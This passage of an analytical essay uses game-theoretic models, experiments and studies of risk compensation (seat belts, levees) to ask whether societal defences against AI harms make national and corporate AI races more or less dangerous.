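If x stays the same, defences favour restraint only if they cut the prize gap by a larger proportion than the harm. Halving both makes no difference to whether restraint is stable. When x is 0.3, restraint is stable only if the harm is more than a fifth of the prize gap.

Defences do little about economic dominance, so they can close only part of the prize gap. Suppose the gap is 80 and economic advantages account for 50 of it. Perfect protection against attack would then cut the gap by at most 37.5%. If defences reduced the harm by more than 37.5%, they would make racing more attractive.

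Nuclear weapons may have narrowed the gap already. James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear arsenal, so even a much stronger country could not safely invade. He worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. If he is right, air filters and vaccine stockpiles would reduce the harm from terrorists more than they would change the consequences of a rival's victory, which in this model makes racing more attractive.

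Pessimism about loss of control has the opposite implication. If most of c comes from a superintelligent system that no vaccine or patch could stop, societal defences will hardly reduce it. They could still protect a country from a human rival, so they would mainly narrow the prize gap. Someone who thinks defences are useless against superintelligence therefore has more reason to expect them to encourage restraint, provided that governments also understand that the defences would not stop such a system.

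Defences may also change x. Better security at the leading labs could stop a slower country from copying a faster one's work. If that lowered x from 0.3 to 0.2, restraint would be stable only if the harm exceeded 30% of the prize gap, up from 20%. Better security could therefore encourage a race even if it did not change A, B or c.

### Three cases

In all of the following cases, x is 0.3, so the temptation is a fifth of the prize gap.

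| | A | B | c | Temptation | Stable outcomes | Each country expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm falls faster: before** | 100 | 20 | 20 | 16 | Restraint or racing | 60 or 40 |
| **Harm falls faster: after** | 90 | 30 | 10 | 12 | Racing | 50 |
| **Prize gap falls faster: before** | 100 | 20 | 10 | 16 | Racing | 50 |
| **Prize gap falls faster: after** | 75 | 45 | 8 | 6 | Restraint or racing | 60 or 52 |
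| **Only harm falls: before** | 100 | 20 | 10 | 16 | Racing | 50 |
| **Only harm falls: after** | 100 | 20 | 5 | 16 | Racing | 55 |

*Harm falls faster.* Two countries are holding back, and each expects a payoff of 60. New defences then cut the prize gap by a quarter and the harm by half. Each government would still like both to hold back, which would give it 60. But it could now expect 62 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate. Each then expects 50, so the better defences have left both countries worse off.

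If the countries had already been racing, though, the same defences would have raised each country's expected payoff from 40 to 50. Whether the defences help therefore depends on what the countries were doing before. With a harm of 10, the defences would have had to bring the prize gap below 50 to preserve restraint.

*The prize gap falls faster.* The countries begin in a prisoner's dilemma. Defences cut the prize gap by 62.5%, from 80 to 30, but cut the harm by only a fifth. Restraint becomes stable, and each country would expect 60 from it, up from 50. Advocates of resilience hope for this result. But the countries are already racing, and neither gains by slowing down alone. Until they find a way to slow down together, they will keep racing and expect 52 each.

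*Only harm falls.* Defences halve the harm without affecting the prize gap. The race continues, and each country gains 5. This is roughly the outcome that Frelinger and Mueller seek, and it is a sensible aim if the race is going to happen anyway. But it makes the race harder to end later, because the prize gap would have to fall below 25 before restraint became stable, instead of below 50 with the original harm.

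The sizes of these numbers matter more than in many such games because each country weighs payoffs by their probabilities. In the payoff tables in *Against racing to AGI*, for example, only the order of the numbers matters. Nobody has measured A, B or c, so the cases show that defences could stop or start a race, but not how likely either is.

### How much trust restraint needs

Even where restraint is stable, a country has to decide whether to rely on its rival to hold back. If the rival does, the country gains c minus the temptation by holding back too. If the rival accelerates, the country loses an amount equal to the temptation by holding back. It should therefore hold back if the probability that its rival will do so is greater than the temptation divided by c.

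In the case where harm falls faster, each country initially needs to be more than 80% sure (16/20) that the other will hold back before it does so itself. After the defences arrive, no amount of trust is enough. In the case where the prize gap falls faster, no amount of trust is enough at first, but 75% is enough once the defences are in place. If the defences had narrowed the gap to 15, with the harm still at 8, each country would have needed to be only 37.5% sure. A government that had no idea what its rival would do, and so put the chance of it holding back at 50%, would then hold back.

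So narrowing the prize gap can still help after restraint has become stable. Defences that reduce the harm can weaken an agreement well before they break it, because each side must be more confident that the other will hold back. Abraham and colleagues want the United States and China to have ways to verify each other's commitments, because in all their games a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

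### When the choice comes round again

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Let C be what each earns in a round when both hold back, and F what a country earns by accelerating alone. If each country must choose one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

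((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

If countries do better in the meantime by developing slowly, so that C is greater than F, they may hold back even when the temptation exceeds the harm, especially if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. But F could easily be greater than C, because faster development brings better products to sell. A long wait then makes restraint harder. Defensive AI could add to the problem if the best protection against cyberattacks comes from the newest models, because a country that accelerates would also be safer while it waits.

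Restraint is more likely if countries can respond to each other. Suppose both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is a long way off, restraint can last provided each country is better off each round when both hold back than when both race.

Even if interim returns are the same at either pace, restraint is stable when

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

The temptation is smaller here because a country that cheats has a head start for only one round. In the case where harm falls faster, the defences left a temptation of 12 and a harm of 10, which was enough to start a race. If AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the temptation falls to 1.2 and restraint holds. Restraint would fail only if that chance rose above about 83%. So defences that would start a race just before AGI might do little damage years earlier, provided that each country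 can quickly detect when the other speeds up.

### What the model leaves out

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. If companies set the pace instead, resilience looks less helpful. It hardly affects a firm's prize gap, which is mostly commercial, but it reduces the harm the firm would suffer in a catastrophe. In this model, it therefore encourages the firm to go faster. Gan and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) both model companies directly, and the latter lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment.

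The assumption that the harm is the same whether one country races or both do also matters. If a second racer added to the danger, holding back could be the best reply to a rival that raced. For example, suppose one racing country causes a harm of 20 and two cause a harm of 40. Joining the race would then add a harm of 20, which exceeds a temptation of 16. Defences that halved these harms would reduce the added harm to 10, less than the temptation, and so remove that reason to stay out.

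The assumption that somebody always builds AGI may also exaggerate how useful it is to protect the loser. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, nobody builds superintelligence if both countries keep an agreement to hold back, and each gets a payoff of zero. A country that breaks the agreement has no competitor, so it either wins or causes a catastrophe. It is tempted to break the agreement if (1 − P)W > PD, where P is the chance of catastrophe, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the temptation disappears once P exceeds 10%.

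The loser's payoff doesn't appear in that condition, so making defeat safer doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat. That temptation still grows if a catastrophe would do less harm. If defences cut D from nine times W to four, a country would hold back only if the chance of catastrophe were above 20%.

Protecting the loser would still reduce the trust needed for a country to hold back, because it would lose less if its rival cheated. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth −100, and a catastrophe is worth −900 and has a probability of 20%. Each country would hold back if it was more than about 44% sure that its rival would too. If defences reduced the loss from losing to 20, it would need to be only about 32% sure.

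Countries in Abraham and colleagues' model cannot attack each other's AI programmes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China both end up choosing sabotage, though cooperation would bring them the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes strengthens the pressure to compete, while adding shared dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. Protection against sabotage might therefore ease the competition, but countries protected against the shared dangers could have less reason to cooperate.

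Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same beliefs. In practice one may be less worried than the other, and a single unworried country is enough to start a race. If the temptation is 16, and one government puts the harm at 20 and the other at 15, the second will accelerate and the first will follow.

Reducing the harm from a catastrophe usually encourages countries to race, but it can have the opposite effect on a country that races mainly because it fears its rival's carelessness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason to come first that a country has if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The premium is the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the chances the country gives its own AI and its rival's of being safe. If a catastrophe would do 100 units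 of harm, and a government thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe but its rival's only 70%, the premium is 20. Defences that halved the harm would cut the premium to 10, giving the country less reason to race.

Finally, the two countries in the model are identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops this assumption by letting one country be ahead of the other. Countries can also differ in how well they are protected, and protecting only one of them can be enough to start a race.

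In the earlier case where harm falls faster, A was 100, B was 20, c was 20 and both countries held back. If only one country builds the defences, its own B rises to 30 and its harm falls to 10, but its A remains 100 because its rival is as vulnerable as before. Its temptation is now 14, which is more than 10, so it accelerates.

The unprotected country's A falls to 90, because winning would give it less power over a well-defended rival. Its temptation is also 14, but its harm is still 20, so it would hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. Since it cannot, it races as well. The protected country now expects 55 and the unprotected one 35, down from 60 each.

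Sharing the defences would not stop this race, because both countries would then have a temptation of 12 and a harm of 10. It would raise the unprotected country's expected payoff from 35 to 50 but lower the protected country's from 55 to 50, which gives the protected country a reason to keep its defences to itself.

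## Models with time, unequal rivals and several companies

In the simplest two-country game, both sides start as equals and choose a pace once. Real governments can wait, learn and respond to each other, and one of them is usually ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a race in which two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology and decide when to use it.

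### Two states that can wait

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It then decides whether to wait or to deploy the technology, which means building it and using it to seek a lasting advantage over the other state. If it deploys, it also chooses a version. The most capable version it can build is the most likely to win the race, but also to cause a disaster. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. This gives a state below level 3 a reason to wait, but its rival may win first.

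The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, while a disaster gives both states −1. Stafford and colleagues call e the enmity between the states. It lies between 0 and 1, so losing is worse than winning but better than a disaster.

If researchers make the most capable version less likely to cause a disaster, each use of it is safer. But states that had been waiting, or settling for the weaker version, may then switch to the most capable one, which is a risk-compensation effect. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most capable versions at once if the risk of doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version.

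The following figures come from solving the game with the values in that example, where one state starts a level ahead and the weaker version always carries a 5% risk. If more than one outcome is stable, the figures are for the least dangerous one.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most capable version | Overall chance of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Overall chance of disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
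| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 8% | 9% | 9% |

When enmity is low, cutting the most capable version's risk from 25% to 16% more than quadruples the overall chance of disaster from 4%, because both states stop waiting and deploy it. When enmity is high, both states already deploy it at 25%, so the same improvement doesn't make them less cautious and everyone is safer. Once the risk is below 17%, further improvements help at either level of enmity. But even if the most capable version became as safe as the weaker one, the overall chance of disaster for the low-enmity states would be about 5%, still above the original 4%.

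Such a large reversal is probably rare. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager on an interactive version of a closely related model, thinks competition can cancel out the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but that an increase in risk is highly unlikely in practice. The jump in the table also arises partly because each state has so few versions to choose from. With more versions, a state could respond to a small improvement by taking only slightly more risk.

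### Less damage instead of fewer disasters

Stafford and colleagues vary the probability of a disaster, whereas societal resilience mainly reduces the damage. Their result still applies to resilience, because the states' choices depend only on how bad losing is compared with a disaster. If defences halve the damage from a disaster, losing becomes twice as bad relative to it, and the states behave as if enmity had doubled.

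With a 25% risk and enmity at 0.3, halving the damage would therefore raise the chance of disaster from 4% to 27%. Disasters would be half as harmful but about seven times as likely, so the expected harm would more than triple. In this respect resilience is worse than a safety improvement, which at least makes each deployment less likely to go wrong. If the states were already deploying at every opportunity, though, resilience would reduce the harm without changing their behaviour.

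Defences can also reduce the harm of losing. If they halve both that harm and the damage from a disaster, the states behave as before. If they cut the harm of losing from 0.6 to 0.15 while halving the damage from a disaster, the chance of disaster falls from 27% to 4%. As in the two-country game, defences encourage restraint only if they reduce the harm of losing by a larger proportion than the damage from a disaster.

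A third possibility is that defences make a rival's technology fail when it is used. Stafford and colleagues allow for this, and a state has less reason to gamble on technology that probably won't work. But defences that stop only the weaker version can lead states to use the more dangerous one. Suppose enmity is 0.3, the most capable version carries a 22% risk, and the two states are level. If the weaker version fails harmlessly half the time, both states would use it. If better defences raised that failure rate to 65%, both would switch to the most capable version. At 70%, the weaker version would be so unlikely to work that it would also be stable for both to wait.

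It also matters which country the defences protect. A race between unequal rivals is more dangerous than one between equals when enmity is high and the country that is behind still has a reasonable chance of winning. That country may deploy an AI system it barely understands, and the country that is ahead may hurry to finish the race before that causes a disaster. The country that is behind has less reason to gamble if its rival's defences protect it too than if the rival keeps them to itself. So if the United States is ahead, its safety depends partly on how much China thinks it would suffer by losing.

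The state that is behind waits when enmity is moderate or its chance of winning is small. In these cases, the race becomes more dangerous if that state catches up. Helping a weak rival build better AI is therefore much riskier than helping it build better hospitals.

### When a small lead decides the race

Advocates of resilience expect defences to make races less decisive, so that a country a few months behind is no longer at its rival's mercy. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

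In their model, each state chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its performance k is its research capability minus s. If it wins, it deploys the technology and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Its chance of winning is

e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′)),

where k′ is its rival's performance, m is decisiveness, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

A state gains more by lowering its safety level when the race is more decisive, meaning m is higher. Suppose two equally capable states are both at the maximum safety level, and one lowers its own to 0.9. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5%, a small gain for accepting a 10% chance of disaster if it wins. If m is 10, its chance of winning rises to 73%.

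Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would achieve. Physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on the bomb. But the United States had entered the war by then, which would have encouraged it to hurry anyway.

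This finding supports the hopeful argument if winning means overpowering the other country, but not if it means finishing the research first. In the model, decisiveness is how reliably better research leads to getting the technology first, which vaccine stockpiles and hospital backups don't affect. They could make a lead less decisive later, when a country that already has the technology tries to use it against a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in models of war the same parameter represents the advantage of attack, which defences do reduce.

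Lower decisiveness could also make it safer for rivals to reveal how advanced they are. Two states that discover they are close in a highly decisive race both cut corners. In a less decisive race, openness reduces the danger on average, because a state that learns it is far behind competes less. In one simulation, openness becomes the safer policy once decisiveness (m) falls below about 6. This would help any agreement that required the United States and China to inspect each other's AI programmes.

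But Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states are less careful when a disaster would cost them less, and the effect can be large. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the cost of losing relative to a disaster, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead is 0.3 and losing costs 30% as much as a disaster, the leader is completely safe. If defences halve the damage from a disaster, losing costs 60% as much as a disaster, so the leader's safety level falls to 0.5 and it has a 50% chance of causing one.

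### Three companies and a commercial prize

In Gan's model, three labs compete for commercial leadership, and the catastrophe is a loss of control over AI. The shared rule that lengthens the dangerous period from 18 to 69 months also leaves more time for safety research. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the rule reduces that chance to 6%.

Racing labs go faster for two reasons. A lab that delays is less likely to win the prize, and each lab considers only its own third of the losses that its speed could cause.

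Gan combines these by asking how much cumulative hazard (roughly the sum of the monthly risks) an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the month has to remove only 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the profits later. The contest adds 2.5 points, for a total of 2.75. Because each lab counts only a third of the hazard, it requires three times that reduction, or about 8.3 points.

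Since one force multiplies the other, the share of the extra risk that each explains depends on which one Gan removes first.

| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Force | Share if the contest goes first | Share if the uncounted hazard goes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | Contest | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| | Uncounted hazard | 9% | 61% | 35% |
| **25%** | Contest | 69% | 20% | 44% |
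| | Uncounted hazard | 31% | 80% | 56% |

The contest therefore has a larger effect on average than the uncounted hazard when the danger is very high, but a smaller one when the danger is more modest. Gan took the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the racing speed that Gan assumes, because the labs' impatience and the uncounted hazard would already make them go faster than that. Surveys of AI researchers have given median estimates of 5–10%, though those estimates cover a much wider range of futures than a race at full speed.

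Civil defences hardly weaken either of the forces driving the race. The prize is commercial, and defensive AI might even enlarge it if hospitals and banks want to buy the best available protection. Defences also don't make a lab bear the harm it causes to others.

Defences might turn some catastrophes into accidents that the industry survives, though only against systems weak enough for filters, patches and backups to matter. Gan does not model such defences, but one can estimate their effect by reducing the hazard while leaving the contest unchanged.

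If defences averted one catastrophe in ten, labs would raise the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to more than 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would rise slightly, from 75% to between 76% and 78%. If defences averted half of all catastrophes, labs would put everything they could into research, but the chance would still fall to 57%, compared with 50% if they had not sped up. Weak protection against loss of control could therefore be worse than none, while strong protection would help despite the faster race.

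Labs speed up less in response to better safety research than to better defences. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the chance of catastrophe to 66%, when it would have fallen to 63% if labs had not sped up. Better research makes AI less dangerous, but it also makes an extra month of delay more useful, so labs have less reason to rush than when defences only reduce the hazard.

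Gan's game contains no foreign rivals, so it cannot be used to test whether resilience would make governments more willing to impose a common rule. Companies are unlikely to achieve the effect of a common rule through voluntary promises. If one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule and the others were free to respond, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 57%.

### Companies that watch each other

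In Gan's model, labs choose how much computing power to put into research and don't change it afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or of society's preparedness, rises steadily at a speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's AI stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can race at top speed forever, or pace themselves by developing only as fast as the threshold rises.

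A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time, λ, is the same however far the firms are above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold, there are three possibilities.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot sustain pacing, and racing forever is stable.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both stable.
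- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing forever is not.

The limits differ because how much a firm loses by slowing down depends on whether its rival also slows down. When both slow down, each loses some growth but suffers less from the other's progress, so the net loss is based on α − β. When the rival races anyway, a firm that slows down loses the full α.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. If the risk is 1.2, two firms can pace themselves, and neither would want to race forever. If defences reduce the risk to 0.8, the firms can still pace themselves, but they could also get stuck in a race. If defences reduce it to 0.4, the firms can no longer pace themselves.

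If preparedness advances faster, so that g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the limits fall to 0.3 and 0.6. Pacing is then possible even with a risk of 0.4, because firms that stay within the threshold already develop at 70% of top speed and have less to gain by exceeding it. Defences that steadily expand what society can handle may therefore encourage restraint, whereas defences that only make exceeding the threshold less dangerous discourage it. Better preparedness can prevent a reckless race, but it also raises the speed of restrained development from 50% to 70% of the maximum.

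Defences may also come too late. If AI is already far ahead of the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so the leader may prefer to keep racing. Secrecy also makes pacing harder. When g is 0.5, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can gain a lead worth three months of top-speed development before its rival responds. At an intermediate level of risk, cheating becomes worthwhile if the rival's response is delayed long enough. Independent inspectors inside the labs could shorten that delay.

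Firms can easily pause and restart in that model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again, and that the danger comes from developing new AI, not from using existing AI. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the percentage gain in its profits from further development no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. For example, if another month of development would raise profits by 3% but carry a 4% risk of disaster, both firms will already have stopped. If defences halve that risk to 2%, they may continue.

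Whether the firms stop also depends on trust. If each thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, and it takes time to notice that a rival has stopped, both race until disaster. With more trust, both may stop immediately. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. Societal defences such as vaccine stockpiles do little to resolve this problem, because a firm can't learn its rival's intentions from them.

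### What the winner gains and the loser suffers

These models largely agree that making a disaster less harmful weakens the reason to be careful. The exception is Tan, who considers a race in which catastrophe would do both countries the same harm whichever of them caused it, so the harm doesn't affect a country's decision whether to move first. Defences that limit the damage can't make a country more reckless if its own restraint wouldn't reduce its exposure. That assumption is plausible for a country that believes its rival will deploy dangerous AI regardless, but less so for one whose rival is waiting to see what it does.

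The models disagree more about what happens when defences make losing less painful. In the models by Stafford and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states become more careful. In Gan's model, the change matters little because the labs are competing for customers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it can make restraint harder.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the risk is 0.6, so that pacing is possible. If defences halved β, the harm that each side suffers from the other's progress, the lower limit on the risk would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and pacing would break down. Each side would have less to fear from a race, so the threat of a race would no longer be enough to keep both sides pacing. Jervis had the same worry about states so well protected that they would lose little if cooperation collapsed.

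The difference comes from what the models assume about the rewards of speed. Stafford and colleagues give the winner the same payoff however soon it wins, so the only reason to hurry is to avoid losing. Making defeat less harmful weakens that reason. Fudenberg and Koh assume that faster development leaves both sides better off, even after allowing for the harm they do each other. Protecting them from each other reduces that harm, which makes racing more rewarding.

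The United States and China have two reasons to hurry: each fears what the other might do with better AI, and each wants benefits such as faster growth and new medicines. Defences would slow them most when fear was the main reason. If they mainly wanted the benefits, they would still have reason to race however safe they felt, and would have less to lose by ending any agreement to slow down.

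## Experiments and field studies: do people take more risk when protected, or when behind?

Most of the formal models predict that states and companies will take more risk if a disaster would do less damage. But real people may ignore a change in the danger, or care more about what a rival is doing. Experiments and field studies can test the prediction, though mostly on individuals.

### An AI race for small stakes

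In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which took them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which took them one and a half. Unsafe play also immediately earned more points, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe play earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

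At the end of the race, a player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it, but only if that player had won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

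The average race should last nine rounds. For a race of that length, the rules imply the following expected payoffs.

| Maximum risk | Both players always Safe | Both players always Unsafe | A single Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Raising the maximum risk makes it disastrous for both players to be reckless throughout, but it hardly changes the reward for getting slightly ahead of a careful rival, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize.

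Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how they would play. Neither prediction held. In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, people played Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

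Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that players were not behaving as their theoretical model predicted. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant in regressions that allow for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The comparison is also less well controlled than the original one, because 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

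Even at face value, the difference amounts to very little risk compensation. If a winner plays Unsafe as often as the average group member, cutting the maximum risk from 60% to 10% would reduce the chance of a setback from 33.5% to 5.6% with unchanged behaviour, or to 6.4% with the extra Unsafe play. The extra Unsafe play would therefore offset about 3% of the reduction.

### Copying a rival and catching up

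After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Such searches can suggest ideas, but they are more likely than a registered test to find coincidences.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. The effect was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in the type of regression planned in advance. Players who chose Unsafe on their first move also tended to choose it more often later.

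The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round (p = 0.048). Without the player's first move in the regression, the result is not significant (p = 0.113). In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

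Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind, but the game's rules could also explain it. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can play Unsafe to collect more points each round without worrying about one. In a real race, however, if a losing country deploys an AI system it barely understands, the system can cause a disaster whether or not the country catches up.

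The experiment somewhat supports the idea that reassurance matters more than the severity of an accident. A large change in severity made little difference to how people played, while a rival's behaviour seemed to matter a good deal. If governments behave similarly, a visible slowdown in Beijing could do more to slow Washington than any change in how much damage an AI accident would cause. It is less clear that vaccines or secure networks would also slow a government. They would have to make it less inclined to copy a rival that was cutting corners, and the experiment gave players no defences that might have done this.

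A setback in the experiment also took money only from the player who suffered it, whereas the harm c in the two-country game falls on both sides. People might be more careful if they could ruin someone else, or less careful if they bore only part of the loss.

### The size of the prize

Fernández Domingos and Han kept the prize at 100 points throughout, so their experiment could not show whether a smaller prize gap reduces risk-taking in a race. They report that people in earlier contest experiments, which did vary the winner's share of the reward, often took greater risks when that share was larger, and also when they had little chance of winning. Both findings fit the hopeful argument, but Fernández Domingos and Han don't say how large the effects were.

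The rules of the AI race suggest that the prize could matter more than the risk. With a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe move against a careful rival raises a player's expected payoff by 40 points, from 59 to 99. Halving the prize from 100 points to 50 would reduce that gain to about 20, while cutting the maximum risk to 10% with the prize still at 100 would increase it only to 50. So the experiment may have found little response to risk partly because risk had little effect on the incentive to get ahead. Repeating it with different prizes would be cheap and would come much closer to testing what advocates of resilience believe.

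Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later ran the same race with seven language models and, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared them with the original participants over the first five rounds. People played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people varied from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe, while each model tended to stay within a narrow range. In their reanalysis of the human data, the rival's last move was again the best predictor of what a person would do.

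Falling behind did not have a consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, it played Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Some models may also be unable to keep track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the new state of the race only 22% of the time. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people, let alone governments, in research on racing.

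### Safer cars

The best-known claim about risk compensation is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that American drivers had cancelled almost all the benefit of new safety features by driving more dangerously. The federal government had begun to require these features in the 1960s. Econlib, an economics website, lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman's analysis of trends over time suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and there were more non-fatal accidents.

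If this were typical, societal defences might do little good in an AI race. But other researchers soon found problems with Peltzman's analysis. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that it combined deaths that should have been analysed separately, and concluded from a corrected version that the rules had saved lives. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find that drivers offset some of the added safety, but much less than the devices had provided.

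National trends are weak evidence for any of these conclusions because roads, cars and drivers all changed over the same years. Seat-belt laws offer a better test, since American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and by the end of the period every state except New Hampshire had one.

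Cohen and Einav looked separately at deaths among people inside cars and among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A seat belt cannot protect people outside the car, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths outside cars should rise as more drivers wear them. In a simple comparison between states, deaths both outside and inside cars are higher where belt use is higher, which suggests that people wear belts more where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time, and used the timing and strictness of seat belt laws to isolate increases in belt use that dangerous roads had not caused.

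Cohen and Einav found that laws letting the police stop a driver just for not wearing a seat belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, while weaker laws raised it by about 11. Each extra percentage point saved about 136 lives a year. Greater belt use had no significant effect on deaths outside cars, so they found no convincing evidence of risk compensation. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists a successful replication from 2023, which linked the stricter laws to a 5–9% fall in deaths inside cars.

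In one version of the analysis, however, states with the stricter laws had about 9% more deaths outside cars. Cohen and Einav could not explain this increase, which disappears in another version. Even if careless driving were the cause, it would cancel only part of the benefit. About 35,000 people a year died inside cars and 5,000 outside them. If every state had a strict law, the version with the increase would imply about 440 extra deaths outside cars and about 2,100 fewer inside them, so the extra deaths would offset about a fifth of the lives saved.

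Drivers may take less extra risk with seat belts than with anti-lock brakes because they feel better brakes every time they stop, whereas a belt makes no difference until there is a crash. If so, governments might take more extra risk when protected by defences they see working every week, such as software that blocks attacks, than when protected by a stockpile of masks in a warehouse.

### Building behind levees

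People respond much more strongly to flood defences. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared places that gained a levee, an embankment that holds back floodwater, with places that had none. New levees raised the rate of house-building by more than 50%. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades.

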